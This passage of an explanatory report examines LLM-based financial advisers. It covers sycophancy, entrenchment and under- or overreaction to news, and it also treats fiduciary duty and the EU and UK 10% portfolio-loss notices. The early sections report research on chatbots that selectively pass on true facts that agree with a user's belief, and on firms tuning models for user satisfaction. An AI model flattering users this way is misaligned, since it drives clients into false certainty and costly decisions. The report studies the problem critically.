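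Banning chatbots from inventing facts helped, but a chatbot that only selected among true facts still misled some users. To illustrate with the paper's numbers, suppose chip shares have poor prospects, so each headline about them has a 60% chance of being discouraging and a 40% chance of being encouraging. A chatbot that picks one of two headlines at random passes on an encouraging one 40% of the time. One that picks an encouraging headline whenever there is one does so 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²). With the second chatbot, a client who always says the shares will rise would hear about 64 encouraging headlines and 36 discouraging ones in 100 rounds, all true. Each encouraging headline multiplies the client's odds by 1.5, so a surplus of 12 is enough to raise the client's confidence in the shares from 50% to 99%.

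A user who is less than about 71% confident in a false belief voices enough doubts that the same chatbot pushes them back towards the truth on average, while a more confident user drifts further from it. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026) models the process with different mathematics and also finds a critical threshold, beyond which agreeing feedback turns a slight initial leaning into a fixed conviction.

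Dropping premise 4 does not fully protect the user. When Chandra and colleagues gave the user full knowledge of the chatbot's strategy, so that the user had to learn only the value of π, false certainty became much rarer. But a chatbot that selects true facts is harder to detect than one that invents facts, and it still produced false certainty more often than an impartial chatbot whenever π was 0.2 or more.

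Only premise 5 fails for an investor. The client with the chip shares can see prices, and nobody at the chatbot company chooses them. Suppose that in every round the client also saw one independent headline, as informative as the chatbot's. Over 100 rounds, these would produce a surplus of about 20 discouraging headlines. That would not quite offset the surplus of 28 from a chatbot that always selects for agreement. But Chandra and colleagues roughly estimate π at 50% to 70% for real models, and at 60% the chatbot's surplus is only about 9, so the outside evidence would outweigh it.

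An experiment in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) supports the value of unselected evidence. In it, 557 people tried to discover a rule about sets of three numbers from examples supplied by a chatbot. Only 5.9% found the rule with ordinary GPT-5.1, compared with 29.5% when the chatbot showed random examples that fitted it.

However, prices are much weaker evidence than this suggests when the belief is about long-run returns. In the earlier example, a 20% fall over a year was only about 1.5 times as likely if shares were expected to return no more than cash as if they were expected to return 5% more. A bad year on the market therefore counts for about as much as one headline in the model, and a client can have a hundred conversations with the chatbot in that time. Prices are also open to interpretation, so a client who asks the chatbot what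 the October fall means is again letting it choose the evidence.

The argument holds for a belief such as "AI shares will do well over the next ten years", but less strongly, because clients also read newspapers and talk to other people. It does not hold for "chip shares cannot fall by a quarter", which the client could disprove by checking the account. The client's belief that AI shares will keep rising is between these two, and after the fall it could easily turn into the ten-year belief. A service can interrupt this process by showing the client the best evidence on both sides, whatever opinion they have stated, and by reporting the loss to the house fund as a plain figure.

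### Is confirming a false market view a breach of duty?

For an American investment adviser, the question falls under both the duty of care and the duty of loyalty, which together make up the fiduciary duty. The duty of care covers the quality of the advice and, under the SEC's 2019 interpretation, includes a reasonable investigation so that the advice is not based on materially inaccurate or incomplete information. Under the duty of loyalty, an adviser must not put its own interests ahead of the client's, and must fully and fairly disclose any conflict of interest that might incline it, consciously or not, to give advice that is not disinterested.

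Suppose M1 Advisor told the client in November that AI shares would keep rising and that all the chip shares were worth holding. If the model gave this advice because the client had already expressed the same view, the advice had no reasonable basis, since a client's confidence does not replace an investigation, and M1 would have breached its duty of care. It would be a breach even if chip shares then rose, just as an honest and well-researched forecast is not a breach merely because it fails. A regulator would have to find out what the service relied on, which a single transcript may not show. Running the same question again for a client with the opposite view would provide better evidence.

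Agreeing with the client's forecast is a milder fault when it doesn't lead to a bad recommendation. If the service endorsed the forecast but still advised selling $15,000 of shares because of the house, the recommendation would be suitable. The endorsement could be careless, though, and it could do harm if it persuaded the client to ignore the rest of the message.

Loyalty is harder to establish because an LLM has no savings or career to protect, so the relevant interests are the firm's. A firm that charges a percentage of the assets it manages earns more when clients stay invested, and one that charges a subscription earns more when they stay subscribed. If the firm instructs the model to keep clients happy, or picks the version with the best satisfaction scores, its own interest may be shaping the advice. A client's lawyer would look for such an instruction. Powdthavee found that a system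 prompt written to maximise user satisfaction weakened the models' fraud warnings by 0.44 points on the five-point scale, although every reply still contained a warning.

A firm would answthat every adviser hopes clients will like the advice, and that this cannot be disloyal in itself. It could add that sycophancy may not be profitable. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable. But Batista and Griffiths review earlier research in which users rated sycophantic replies more highly and wanted to use the system again. The commercial incentive is therefore uncertain in general, but a particular firm could use its own records to determine whether it has one.

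Confirming a client's market view without support is best read as a failure of care, and also as a failure of loyalty when the firm's interests explain it. A firm that rents a model without knowing that it tends to agree with clients in this way has a problem of care. If the firm's tests reveal the tendency and it leaves the model alone because agreeable replies keep clients subscribed, it has a problem of loyalty too. The distinction matters because firms often deal with conflicts of interest through disclosure and consent, and disclosure does not fix a careless recommendation. Even as a remedy for the conflict, a notice that "this assistant may tend to agree with you" would be weak if Chandra and colleagues are right about informed users.

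Clients may still ask for a one-sided answer, such as the best case for holding chip shares. The service can give one if it labels the answer as one side of the argument and does not present it as its recommendation. Repeated requests do not make that case suitable advice.

Brokers face similar questions under Regulation Best Interest, which has separate obligations on care and conflicts of interest. Firms in the EU and the UK must also act in clients' best interests and manage conflicts. A company owes neither duty if its general-purpose chatbot falls outside these regimes. If such a chatbot told a client that AI shares will keep rising, the client would have to rely on consumer-protection law and would probably need to show a misleading statement of fact. An opinion about the future that agrees with the client's view often does not meet that test.

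## Models that update too little without any pressure from the client

Suppose the client with the chip shares asks in November whether to keep them and says nothing about AI. The service gives the same answer as in September, which is to hold. The client applied no pressure, so sycophancy does not explain the answer. One of three other faults might:

- Missing information: the news of the fall never reached the model.
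- Knowledge conflict: the news reached the model, but its answer followed what it had learned in training.
- Under-response: the model revised its estimate in the right direction, but by too little.

These faults need different remedies. Better search supplies missing information, but it doesn't help a model that has the news and gives it too little weight. A firm that stores its prompts can start by checking whether the October prices were in the model's input. If they were, it can ask the model the same question about an invented company with the same figures. If the model recommends selling only the invented company, its prior knowledge of the real one is probably keeping it from responding to the figures. Under-response is the hardest fault to establish, because the firm needs to know how far the estimate should have moved.

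### Missing information

A model with a search tool can still miss the news. The OpenAI models that Ross and Lo tested never searched when search was merely available, and a model that does search can retrieve the wrong pages.

Tao, Li and Fan (2026), in *ForecastGym*, measured how much the choice of search service matters. They took 150 open questions from prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price works as a forecast. Every two days for two weeks from 14 September 2026, they queried four commercial search services about these questions and stored the results. They later gave these results, in their original order, to GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which had to give a probability at each stage without seeing the market price.

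All four models forecast less accurately than the market. Where the gap was large, Tao and colleagues attribute nearly three times as much of it to public information the models missed as to information they misread. They used the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Changing the search service moved a model's score by up to 0.043, more than the spread between the models. This was also more than the 0.035 by which the market's opening prices, which scored 0.215, beat always answering 50%.

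The size of the models' revisions had a correlation of only 0.26 with moves in the market price. This could mean the models updated too little, but missing information would produce the same pattern.

Old searches are also hard to reconstruct. When Tao and colleagues repeated their queries after the outcomes were known, the results revealed or nearly revealed the answer for up to 92% of the questions, despite date filters. A firm therefore needs to save its search results in October if it wants to know in December what its service could have found then.

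### Stale knowledge and mixed evidence

A model's training knowledge becomes outdated after the cutoff but still affects how the model interprets newer material. Researchers call a contradiction between that knowledge and the newer material a knowledge conflict. For example, a model whose training data on chip companies came from a boom might treat a later report of falling orders as a brief setback.

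Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Your AI, Not Your View*, looked for such conflicts in six models, using 427 large American companies. A separate model invented arguments for buying and for selling each share, and every argument predicted a price change of 5%. The tested model received equal numbers of arguments on both sides and had to answer "buy" or "sell". It did this ten times for each share, with the arguments in random order, which gave a preference score:

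preference score = |buy answers − sell answers| / 10

The arguments cancelled out, so the researchers took a consistent choice as a sign of a preference learned in training. Average scores for technology companies ranged from 0.39 for GPT-4.1 to 0.90 for Llama 4 Scout. The score does not show which way a model leaned. A model that chose at random would average about 0.25, so GPT-4.1's preferences were fairly weak.

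Lee and colleagues then took the group of shares on which each model had the strongest preferences and gave it more arguments against its preferred choice than for it. They measured how often it changed its mind:

flip rate = answers that reversed the original preference / all answers

All six models had flip rates close to 1 when they were given only opposing arguments. The rates dropped sharply when any supporting arguments were included, even though most of the arguments were still opposing. Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek-V3, which had the strongest preferences, were especially unlikely to switch.

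The models had clearly processed the new information, since they reversed themselves when all of it pointed one way. They updated too little when the evidence was mixed, as market evidence nearly always is. It was mixed for chip shares at the end of November, for example.

A low flip rate can be reasonable. In one test, models saw three opposing arguments and two supporting ones, and a model with good reasons to favor a company could sensibly keep its view against such a slim majority. The researchers also tested equal numbers of arguments on each side but made the opposing ones stronger, with a predicted change of 15% against 5% for the supporting ones. Most models still switched less than 60% of the time, which is harder to excuse.

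The second test, on investment style, found that all six models leaned towards contrarian arguments, those for buying shares that have done badly, over arguments for following the trend, although in two models the lean could have been due to chance. A contrarian model would tend to treat the October fall as a reason to keep chip shares, or even to buy more, before the client had expressed any view.

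Lee and colleagues warn that their design is poorly suited to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer and so can add up the percentages. For example, two gains of 5% and three losses of 5% make a net loss, so the model answers "sell". The test would then measure arithmetic instead of bias. Most leading models now reason this way, so the 2025 flip rates may no longer apply to them.

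Current models also differ widely in how readily they accept outside information. In Shapira and colleagues' test, Claude Sonnet 5 adopted a credible source's suggestion far more often than Claude Opus 5 did, so a service built on Sonnet 5 might be more likely to follow a bad source than to ignore a good one.

### Moving in the right direction by too little

The best-known evidence of under-response comes from a test called EvolveCast, which Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, built from questions on the forecasting site Metaculus. Each of its 1,613 items pairs a question about a future event with a news story. The model gives a probability without the story and another with it, and the researchers compare the change with the change in the forecast of the site's users:

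model's change: Δp = p after the news − p before

human change: Δh = h after the news − h before

Directional agreement is the share of items on which the human and model forecasts both rose, both fell or both stayed the same. The measure of size is the average of (Δp − Δh)², where Δp is the change in the model's forecast and Δh is the change in the human's. If the human forecast rises from 40% to 60% and the model's rises from 40% to 50%, the directions agree and the squared difference is 0.01.

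Comparing models with people is sensible because the final outcome would be a poor standard for judging an update. A forecaster who raises their estimate of the chance of a crash from 5% to 15% after bad news may have reasoned well even if no crash follows.

The largest reasoning model in the test, with 8 billion parameters (numbers set during training), agreed with humans on the direction of the forecast change for 34% of items. Agreement rose to 49% when the model was asked only whether the forecast should go up, go down or stay the same. Random guessing among three answers would give 33%, about the same as the first result. Giving the model all the earlier news as well as the latest story lowered agreement to 30% and 44%, respectively.

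Yuan and colleagues conclude that models often move in the right direction but far too little. Their data support this less firmly than their wording suggests. The models had to answer on a scale from 1 to 10, so when people moved from 60% to 65%, a model could only stay at 6 or jump to 7. The squared difference also doesn't distinguish moving too little from moving too far. If people rose to 60%, a model that rose to 70% would score the same as one that rose to 50%. Finally, the researchers chose each news story by its similarity to a user's comment, so the story may not be what changed people's minds.

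All the models were also small (1.5 to 8 billion parameters), and size matters a great deal in tests of this kind. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, gave models released up to 2024 ten questions about beliefs from psychology experiments. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten correctly, the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash answered five, and the older Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two. In a forecasting task, the smaller models also overreacted, predicting that recent movements in a series of numbers would last longer than they did.

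In simple cases, models now mostly update in the right direction. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, tested 15 set-ups that included GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Each model judged how likely an everyday statement was, before and after seeing an extra sentence that people had marked as making it more or less likely. For every set-up, the estimates moved in the right direction on average, by 16 to 29 percentage points.

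The size of the movement depended on how the researcher presented the sentence and asked for the answer. Introducing the sentence with "Someone said that", rather than presenting it as something the model had learned, reduced the movement by 2 to 9 points in 13 of the 15 set-ups. Some reduction is reasonable because hearsay is weaker evidence, but the models also moved in the wrong direction more often. Asking for five weighted estimates instead of one reduced the movement by as much as 13.7 points, but hardly changed it in some set-ups. A service could therefore respond less to the same chip news because its software labels the news differently.

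Jhang does not say whether the models moved far enough, because the data show only which direction was correct. He also notes that the main text of the EvolveCast paper does not directly compare how far models and people moved. The often-repeated finding that language models under-respond to news is therefore weakly supported even for the small models, and it should not be applied to current ones without a new test.

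Current reasoning models do well when a problem states all the probabilities. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports that models of every family and release year updated inaccurately when they answered without reasoning. With reasoning switched on, they set up Bayes' rule correctly, and their remaining errors were arithmetic slips. Such a model should handle the auditor's resignation well if the prompt states that resignations are 20 times as likely at an insolvent issuer as at a solvent one. A news story will not give that number, so the model has to estimate it, and a poor estimate can make the update wrong even when the model applies Bayes' rule correctly.

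Larger models can also move too far. *BayesBench* (2026) tested seven openly available models with 3 to 70 billion parameters by giving them evidence over several turns of a conversation. In a task about coin tosses, some of the larger models made extreme predictions when the correct answer was still moderate. An adviser that overreacted this way to a few bad weeks for chip shares might tell every client to sell, including those who won't need the money for decades.

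### Revisions that the starting belief predicts

Most of these tests need a correct answer or a group of human forecasters to compare with. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure of belief entrenchment that needs neither. Belief entrenchment is a systematic tendency to revise beliefs in favour of what one already believed.

Their idea is that a rational reasoner cannot predict the direction of its own next revision. If it knew that more thought would raise its estimate from 80% to 86%, it should already be at 86%. Over many questions, then, high starting beliefs should not tend to rise and low ones should not tend to fall. The researchers test this by fitting a straight line:

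revision = β₀ + M × starting belief + error

The slope M is the Martingale Score. It should be zero for a rational reasoner, and it is positive for an entrenched one. Here are two reasoners who answer the same four questions:

| Starting belief | Entrenched reasoner ends at | Rational reasoner ends at |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14% | 30% |
| 40% | 38% | 30% |
| 60% | 62% | 50% |
| 80% | 86% | 90% |

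The entrenched reasoner's revisions are −6, −2, +2 and +6 points. Each extra 10 points of starting belief adds 2 points to the revision, so M is 0.2. The rational reasoner's revisions are larger, at +10, −10, −10 and +10 points, but they do not rise or fall steadily with starting belief, so M is zero.

He et al. applied the score to six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4. The models forecast events, took positions on contested opinions and judged whether a conference should accept a research paper. A second model read each step of their reasoning and estimated the belief it expressed. When the models reasoned alone, the score was positive in 51 of 54 set-ups. It averaged 0.037 per step for forecasts, 0.086 for papers and 0.103 for opinions. At 0.037, a forecast that starts 40 points above the average tends to gain about 1.5 points more at each step than one that starts at the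 average.

Entrenchment was associated with worse forecasts. Making two copies of a model argue opposite sides reduced it, but telling the models to consider that they might be wrong barely did. DeepSeek R1 was clearly the least entrenched of the six models, and the only one its developer had trained extensively to reason before answering. Developers now train most leading models this way, but He and colleagues left a proper study of such models to later work. They also studied how a model's beliefs changed as it reasoned, and did not test how it responded to new evidence from outside. Their result is a reason not to assume that a service will reconsider its September advice if it just thinks for longer, but it does not show what happens when the service reads the October prices.

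A low score does not prove that a model updates enough. A model that ignored all news would never revise anything, so its slope would be exactly zero, the same as a perfect reasoner's.

The other weakness is noise in the measured starting belief. Suppose a model's true belief is 60% but the measurement gives 70%. If the next measurement is accurate, the belief appears to fall by 10 points although nothing has changed. Readings that are too high tend to precede apparent falls, and readings that are too low precede apparent rises, which pushes the slope down. If the errors in the two measurements are unrelated, then:

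measured slope = (M × s² − e²) / (s² + e²)

Here s and e are the standard deviations of the true starting beliefs and the measurement error. With a true M of 0.05, s of 25 points and e of 10 points, the measured slope is about −0.09, so the noise makes an entrenched model look as though it overreacts. Such noise would have made the positive scores that He and colleagues found too low, so it does not undermine them. It is a greater problem for a firm that tests its own system and finds no entrenchment.

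Even after correcting for this bias, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* that models overreacted to new results, the opposite of entrenchment. They asked five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, to choose a series of chemistry and biology experiments, and showed them the results after each round. The models overreacted on every task, and the first results moved their beliefs about three times as far as later ones.

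The two findings are compatible. The models that He and colleagues tested mostly had their own reasoning to go on, while those in the later test received new data in every round. An LLM-based adviser that gets new prices and headlines looks more like the models in the later test, so overreaction is at least as serious a worry as entrenchment. But laboratory results are cleaner than financial news, and neither team tested investment advice.

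### Agents that write down their forecast

Yuan and colleagues suspect that models treat news as background text and do not use it to revise a probability. If so, making the model keep an explicit forecast may help. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes an agent that stores a probability with a short summary of the evidence for it, and rewrites both whenever it finds something new. Forecasts were more accurate when the model revised the probability directly than when a formal Bayesian calculation did so using the model's estimates of how strong each piece of evidence was. The formal calculation can be only as good as those estimates.

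Forecasting agents can revise their estimates a great deal. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) describes one estimating whether a share would reach $188 in a particular week. It found a reported daily high of $189.33 and put the probability at 98%. It then questioned whether that price counted under the question's rules, and cut its forecast to 58%, then 47%, and finally 45%. Forecasts generally improved between the first and last recorded beliefs, although greater confidence did not always mean greater accuracy.

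In Tao and colleagues' test, models that carried written notes from one stage to the next also had half as much text to process as models that reread all the evidence, and they forecast about as well. For the client with the chip shares, the note might record the chance of a loss that the client cannot afford, and the price and volatility used to estimate it. The service would then have a specific estimate to revise when the price or volatility changed.

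### Telling lasting price moves from passing ones

After a fall, a client wants to know whether the market has overreacted. A model that could tell would give the client a good reason to hold or sell. In *Thinking Fast, Trading Late*, Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can tell, using news about S&P 500 companies from January to July 2026. They used decision models, which are language models that return probabilities for set questions instead of writing replies. One was an open model they had trained on earlier news and share prices, and three were commercial products.

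The researchers hid the companies' names and fixed their main analysis before looking at the 2026 results. After the market closed, each model read the day's news, and the researchers worked out the price move that it implied. They then fitted this equation to 17,188 cases:

move over the next week = a + b × move implied by the news + c × actual move that day

Both moves exclude market-wide and industry-wide effects. If a model can pick out lasting moves, b should be positive, because prices continue in the direction that the news justifies. If the rest of the day's move was an overreaction, c should be negative, because that part reverses. For the researchers' own model, b was −0.044 and c was −0.015, and neither was distinguishable from zero. The commercial model they examined most closely did no better, with a b of −0.076. It also classified 5,021 price moves as too small for the news,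 but on average those prices had not caught up 20 trading days later.

The commercial models extracted some information from the news. Their readings before the market opened had a small positive correlation (about 0.075) with each share's overnight move. The correlation with the rest of the day's move was about zero, so the opening price already reflected that information. The models' stated probabilities were also overconfident, differing from actual success rates by an average of 21 to 36 percentage points.

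A chatbot that reasons at length might do better than these models, and there might be more to discover about smaller companies. But Dehkordi and colleagues give firms equally good reason to distrust replies such as "the market has overreacted, so hold" and "the fall has further to go, so sell".

Their result also means that a model may be right to barely change its forecast for chip shares after the autumn fall, since the fall was weak evidence about expected returns. But a service can use the client's account to calculate how large a loss the client can still afford, without any view of the market. If its November advice still allows for as large a loss as the client could afford in September, the service has updated too little, however well it forecasts.

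## Telling the client: when, how often and how firmly

Take the client who kept $30,000 in chip shares and can now afford to lose only another $2,500. A service that has worked this out has not helped the client until it does something with the result. The firm has three options:

- It can inform the client: "Your portfolio has fallen 7.5% since September." This satisfies rules that require firms to report losses, and a message of this kind can also correct a wrong price. It does not meet a duty to update, because the client is left with the old recommendation.
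- It can recommend a change: "Sell $15,000 of your chip shares." This meets the duty to update. The new recommendation is also advice, so it has to be suitable.
- It can act for the client by selling the shares. Only a firm with discretion to trade can do this without asking, and for such a firm it is part of the duty to keep the portfolio suitable.

Acting without waiting for the client's approval is the fastest option and protects clients who ignore their messages. But the firm may be relying on outdated information about the client. If a client postponed a house purchase last week and has not told the firm, a recommendation gives them a chance to object before anything is sold.

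### The 10% loss notice

Article 62 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/565* (2016) already sets a precise trigger for contacting a client after a market fall. A firm that manages a portfolio must inform the client when the portfolio's overall value "depreciates by 10 % and thereafter at multiples of 10 %", measured from the start of each reporting period, which is usually three months. The firm must do this by the end of the day the portfolio passes the threshold, or by the end of the next business day if that day is a weekend or holiday.

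Guidance from ESMA (2016) requires firms to value the portfolio at least once a day. A firm could compare the portfolio's value at 6 a.m. with its value at the start of the period, then tell the client by 5 p.m. if it has fallen past the reporting threshold. A firm and a client cannot agree on a higher threshold, according to ESMA (2017). ESMA's *Reporting on the depreciation* (2018) does not require a second notice if the portfolio recovers and then falls through the same threshold again in the same period.

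Suppose an EU firm manages the $100,000 portfolio with $60,000 in chip shares, and a reporting period begins on 1 October. By the end of November the portfolio is down 15%, so the client gets one notice. A second would be due if the portfolio fell to $80,000, when chip shares would be down by a third.

The timing is less reassuring, because on month-end prices the worst month for chip shares would not have triggered a notice. The portfolio was worth about $90,800 on 31 October, a fall of 9.2%. If a new reporting period had begun on 1 November, the client might have received no notice at all, because losses would have been measured from $90,800 and November's fall was less than 7%.

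The client with $30,000 in chip shares would also have heard nothing, because their portfolio fell only 7.5%, from $100,000 to $92,500. But their advice needed updating. They could afford to lose $10,000, exactly 10% of the portfolio, so the notice would have arrived only once they could not afford to lose any more.

Article 62 mainly covers firms that manage portfolios at their own discretion. It also covers accounts that hold leveraged products, where the firm must normally report 10% falls in each product separately. An EU service like M1 Advisor, which recommends trades but cannot make them, would not have to send this notice for ordinary chip shares.

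### Why the UK dropped the notice

The UK inherited the rule from the EU and relaxed it in March 2020, when the pandemic caused markets to fall sharply. Under the measures in the FCA's *10% depreciation notifications*, a portfolio manager still had to send a retail client at least one notice in each reporting period in which the portfolio fell by 10%. The firm could then stop if it warned the client that it might not send more. It also had to explain how to check the portfolio and contact the firm, and direct the client to general market updates so that the client could decide carefully instead of on impulse.

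The Treasury then consulted on the rule's future. According to its *Wholesale Markets Review Consultation Response*, most respondents thought the rule generally did little to protect investors, and the majority wanted it removed. The named respondents were mostly banks, asset managers, exchanges and their trade bodies, and none was a consumer group. The Treasury judged the case for change inconclusive at that stage and promised to talk to consumer groups before deciding.

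HM Treasury's *The Markets in Financial Instruments (Investor Reporting) (Amendment) Regulations 2022* (2022) abolished the notice of a 10% portfolio drop from 18 January 2023. The FCA's *The MiFID Organisational Regulation* (2025) explains that the aim was to reduce the burden on firms while keeping an appropriate degree of protection. The FCA removed the last version of the rule, which applied to some smaller firms, on 23 October 2025. Financial Planning Today's *FCA confirms permanent axe for 10% portfolio drop rule* reports that these firms were mostly financial advisers.

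British portfolio managers must still send periodic statements, usually every quarter. If a client's quarter ended in December, the statement recording the autumn fall would arrive in the new year, by which time the shares could have fallen much further.

### The present position in the EU

The notice still applies in the EU, but the industry wants it removed. In ESMA's *Report on Call for Evidence On the retail investor journey* (2026), firms and trade associations argued that it can cause panic and that a 10% fall is normal for some portfolios and exceptional for others. Holders of certain derivatives get a warning almost every day. Consumer associations thought that knowing about material losses was important for clients, but accepted that the notice could be improved.

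ESMA thinks clients should know about sudden losses, but that a time of market stress may be a bad time for long-term investors to make decisions. It suggested adding context to the warning, or sending it only when a portfolio does worse than a benchmark. Using a benchmark would suit someone saving for retirement, but not the client with the chip shares, who needs the same amount for the house even if everyone else lost money too. Those shares moved with the chip index and would never have underperformed it, so the client would have received no warning.

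In summer 2026 the European Commission asked ESMA to consider whether the rules on periodic reports to clients need simplifying, with advice due by 1 October 2027 (*Request to ESMA for technical advice*, 2026). The Commission expected the wider package of retail investor reforms to pass its final votes by the end of 2026, but the European Parliament voted the package down on 12 November, according to Ostfriesen-Zeitung. The review may now be delayed or changed. The 10% notice remains in force until the Commission amends it.

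### What frequent information does to investors

A respectable theory called myopic loss aversion supports the panic argument. Loss aversion means people feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size, often about twice as strongly. Myopia means judging an investment over short periods. The more often investors check their shares, the more losses they see, and the worse the same shares feel to own.

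Take shares with an expected return of 7% a year and volatility of 16%, and count each point lost as twice as painful as a point gained is pleasant:

felt value = average gain − 2 × average loss

The averages below are in percentage points and count periods without a gain or a loss as zero. They assume that returns follow a bell curve.

| How often the investor looks | Chance of seeing a loss | Average gain | Average loss | Felt value |
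|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every month | 45% | 2.15 | 1.57 | −1.0 |
| Every year | 33% | 10.5 | 3.5 | +3.5 |

An investor who looks every month would rather not own these shares, and one who looks every year is happy to.

Thaler, Tversky and colleagues (1997) tested the idea in *The Effect of Myopia and Loss Aversion on Risk Taking*. Students divided money between two simulated funds, one resembling bonds and the other shares. Those who saw results and chose again every period ended with nearly 60% in the bond-like fund, while those who did so only every 8 or 40 periods ended with about a third in it. Another group saw results every period, but the researchers raised all returns so that none was negative. This group also held mostly shares, which is good evidence that seeing losses caused the effect. But the groups that saw results less often also had fewer chances to trade, so the experiment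 did not separate the effects of the two.

Field studies mostly agree that people who see returns less often take more investment risk. In *Can Myopic Loss Aversion Explain the Equity Premium Puzzle?* (2016), Larson, List and Metcalfe found that professional traders who received price information infrequently put 33% more into risky assets than those who received it often, and made 53% more profit. In *The Display of Information and Household Investment Behavior* (2017), Shaton studied an Israeli rule that stopped retirement funds from displaying returns for periods shorter than a year. Savers then traded less, reacted less to the latest month's results and moved towards riskier funds.

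The effect does not always appear. In *Does Aggregated Returns Disclosure Increase Portfolio Risk Taking?*, Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2017) made the laboratory set-up more realistic, with real funds, and found that showing returns less often did not change how much people invested in shares.

Phone alerts can lead people to trade more and take more risk. In *Attention triggers and investors' risk-taking*, Arnold, Pelster and Subrahmanyam (2022) studied a broker that sent customers messages about particular shares. Trades that followed a message used, on average, 19 percentage points more leverage than other trades. In a 2024 FCA experiment with a mock trading app, push notifications increased the number of trades by 11%. Both kinds of message drew attention to trading opportunities, so they are a poor guide to how clients would respond to a careful notice from an adviser. There is little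 direct evidence on messages from robo-advisers during a market fall, and even less on messages from LLM-based advisers.

Most of this research treats lower risk-taking as the harm, which makes sense for people with decades to invest. But a client who needs the money for a house in 16 months may be right to take less risk. The same alert could frighten a 25-year-old out of a sensible pension and prompt the house buyer to make an overdue sale. Basing alerts on changes in the recommendation, rather than on a fixed percentage, would distinguish the two clients, because the right recommendation changed only for the house buyer.

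A firm can therefore check its recommendations often but message clients rarely. Daily checks are inexpensive and don't alarm clients, who don't see them. The firm would send a message when its recommendation changed, when the law required one, or when it had promised one. For other clients, it could publish a general market update, as the FCA expected in 2020, which anxious clients could choose to read.

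### What silence costs

Advisers cannot rely on clients to find out for themselves. Sicherman, Loewenstein and colleagues found in *Financial Attention* (2016) that investors logged in to their retirement accounts 9.5% less after market declines. A service that updates clients only when they open the app is therefore less likely to reach them when they have lost money.

A late notice costs some clients more than others. Suppose a firm had reviewed both clients on 31 October under the earlier rule, that a further fall of a third should not cost more than the client can still afford to lose. The client who started with $30,000 in chip shares had about $25,400 left and could have kept about $16,200 under the rule. Selling the other $9,200 would have reduced November's loss by about $1,100. The client who started with $60,000 had about $50,800 left and could afford to lose almost nothing more.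 Selling all but about $2,400 would have saved more than $5,500 in November, before any costs or tax.

These savings are clear only in hindsight. If chip shares had risen in November, prompt notices would have cost both clients money. The case for sending them is that each client was unknowingly carrying a risk they could not afford.

### What an adequate notice contains

The EU rule requires, at minimum, a notice that the client's portfolio has fallen. A notice that updates advice needs to include what the adviser recommended before, what has changed, what the adviser recommends now, how sure the adviser is, and what would change the recommendation again.

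An adviser needs to take particular care when stating its confidence, because it can be very unsure about chip shares but quite sure that the client should hold fewer of them. A notice that gave only a "medium confidence" rating would hide this difference.

For the client who kept $30,000 in chip shares, the notice at the end of November might read:

> **Our advice on your chip shares has changed**
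>
> In September we advised you to keep $30,000 of your $100,000 house fund in chip shares. They have since fallen by a quarter, to $22,500. You told us you could afford to lose $10,000, and you have now lost $7,500 of that.
>
> We now recommend selling $15,000 of the shares and moving the money to a savings account. If chip shares then fell by another third, you would lose a further $2,500, instead of the $7,500 you would lose if you kept them all.
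>
> We don't know which way chip shares will go. We estimate a 40% chance that they will be at least 11% lower when you buy the house, which would take your total loss past $10,000. If you are right that they will do very well, the chance is still about 29%. The main argument against selling is that you would miss a $5,000 gain if they rose by a third.
>
> Please tell us if you could delay the purchase or afford a larger loss, because our advice might then change. We will not sell anything for you. You can reply with questions or ask to speak to a person.

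The notice responds seriously to the client's optimism without endorsing it, and it does not depend on predicting the market. A real notice would also have to cover tax and dealing costs.

The adviser would have to begin its message to the client who kept $60,000 by admitting that its September advice to keep all the shares was a mistake. Firms have a reason to present corrections as updates, because a market fall sounds like nobody's fault. AXA Rosenberg, for example, blamed the market.

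The recommendation also belongs in the message itself rather than in an attachment. Respondents told ESMA that only 1% to 10% of online clients open the key information document, a short summary of a product's costs and risks. Sending a notice does not show that the client has read it. Under EU law, a firm can skip a quarterly statement only if it has evidence that the client looked at the equivalent information online during the quarter. A firm could use the same kind of evidence to decide whether to follow up a notice by text message or phone.

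### When the client says no

The client may reply that AI shares always bounce back and refuse to sell anything. An adviser cannot force a sale, and a competent adult can take a risk that the adviser thinks unwise.

British advisers have an established practice for dealing with clients who reject their advice. The FCA's handbook defines an "insistent client" as someone who receives a personal recommendation, decides on a different transaction and wants the firm to arrange it. The firm can refuse. If it agrees, it should make clear that it has not recommended the transaction, explain why, and set out the risks. It should also get the client to acknowledge that the transaction goes against its advice, preferably in the client's own words.

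The client with the chip shares does not quite fit this definition, because refusing to sell is not asking the firm to arrange anything, but the same steps still make sense. The service should also ask why the client is refusing, since one clarifying question greatly reduced mistakes in the experiment by Bakshi and colleagues. The advice should change if the client answers "I can put the house off for five years", which is a new fact, but not if the answer is "They always bounce back", which is a view about the market.

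The way an LLM-based adviser stores the refusal can also affect its later advice. If the software records it as "client prefers to hold chip shares", the model may treat this as a preference in December and recommend holding. The record should state separately that the firm recommended selling $15,000 on 30 November and that the client declined. The acknowledgement then shows that the client made an informed choice, without turning that choice into the firm's advice.

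No regulator has set a rule for how often a system should repeat a rejected recommendation. Repeating it every day would soon teach the client to ignore the service, as almost daily warnings presumably do to holders of derivatives. Never mentioning it again would be wrong too, because a refusal in November is not a decision about every later price. A reasonable approach would be to raise it again in four situations:

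- The client's position gets materially worse. Here, that would be when the shares fall another 11% and the client has lost the full $10,000.
- The client asks something that depends on it, such as how large a mortgage they will need.
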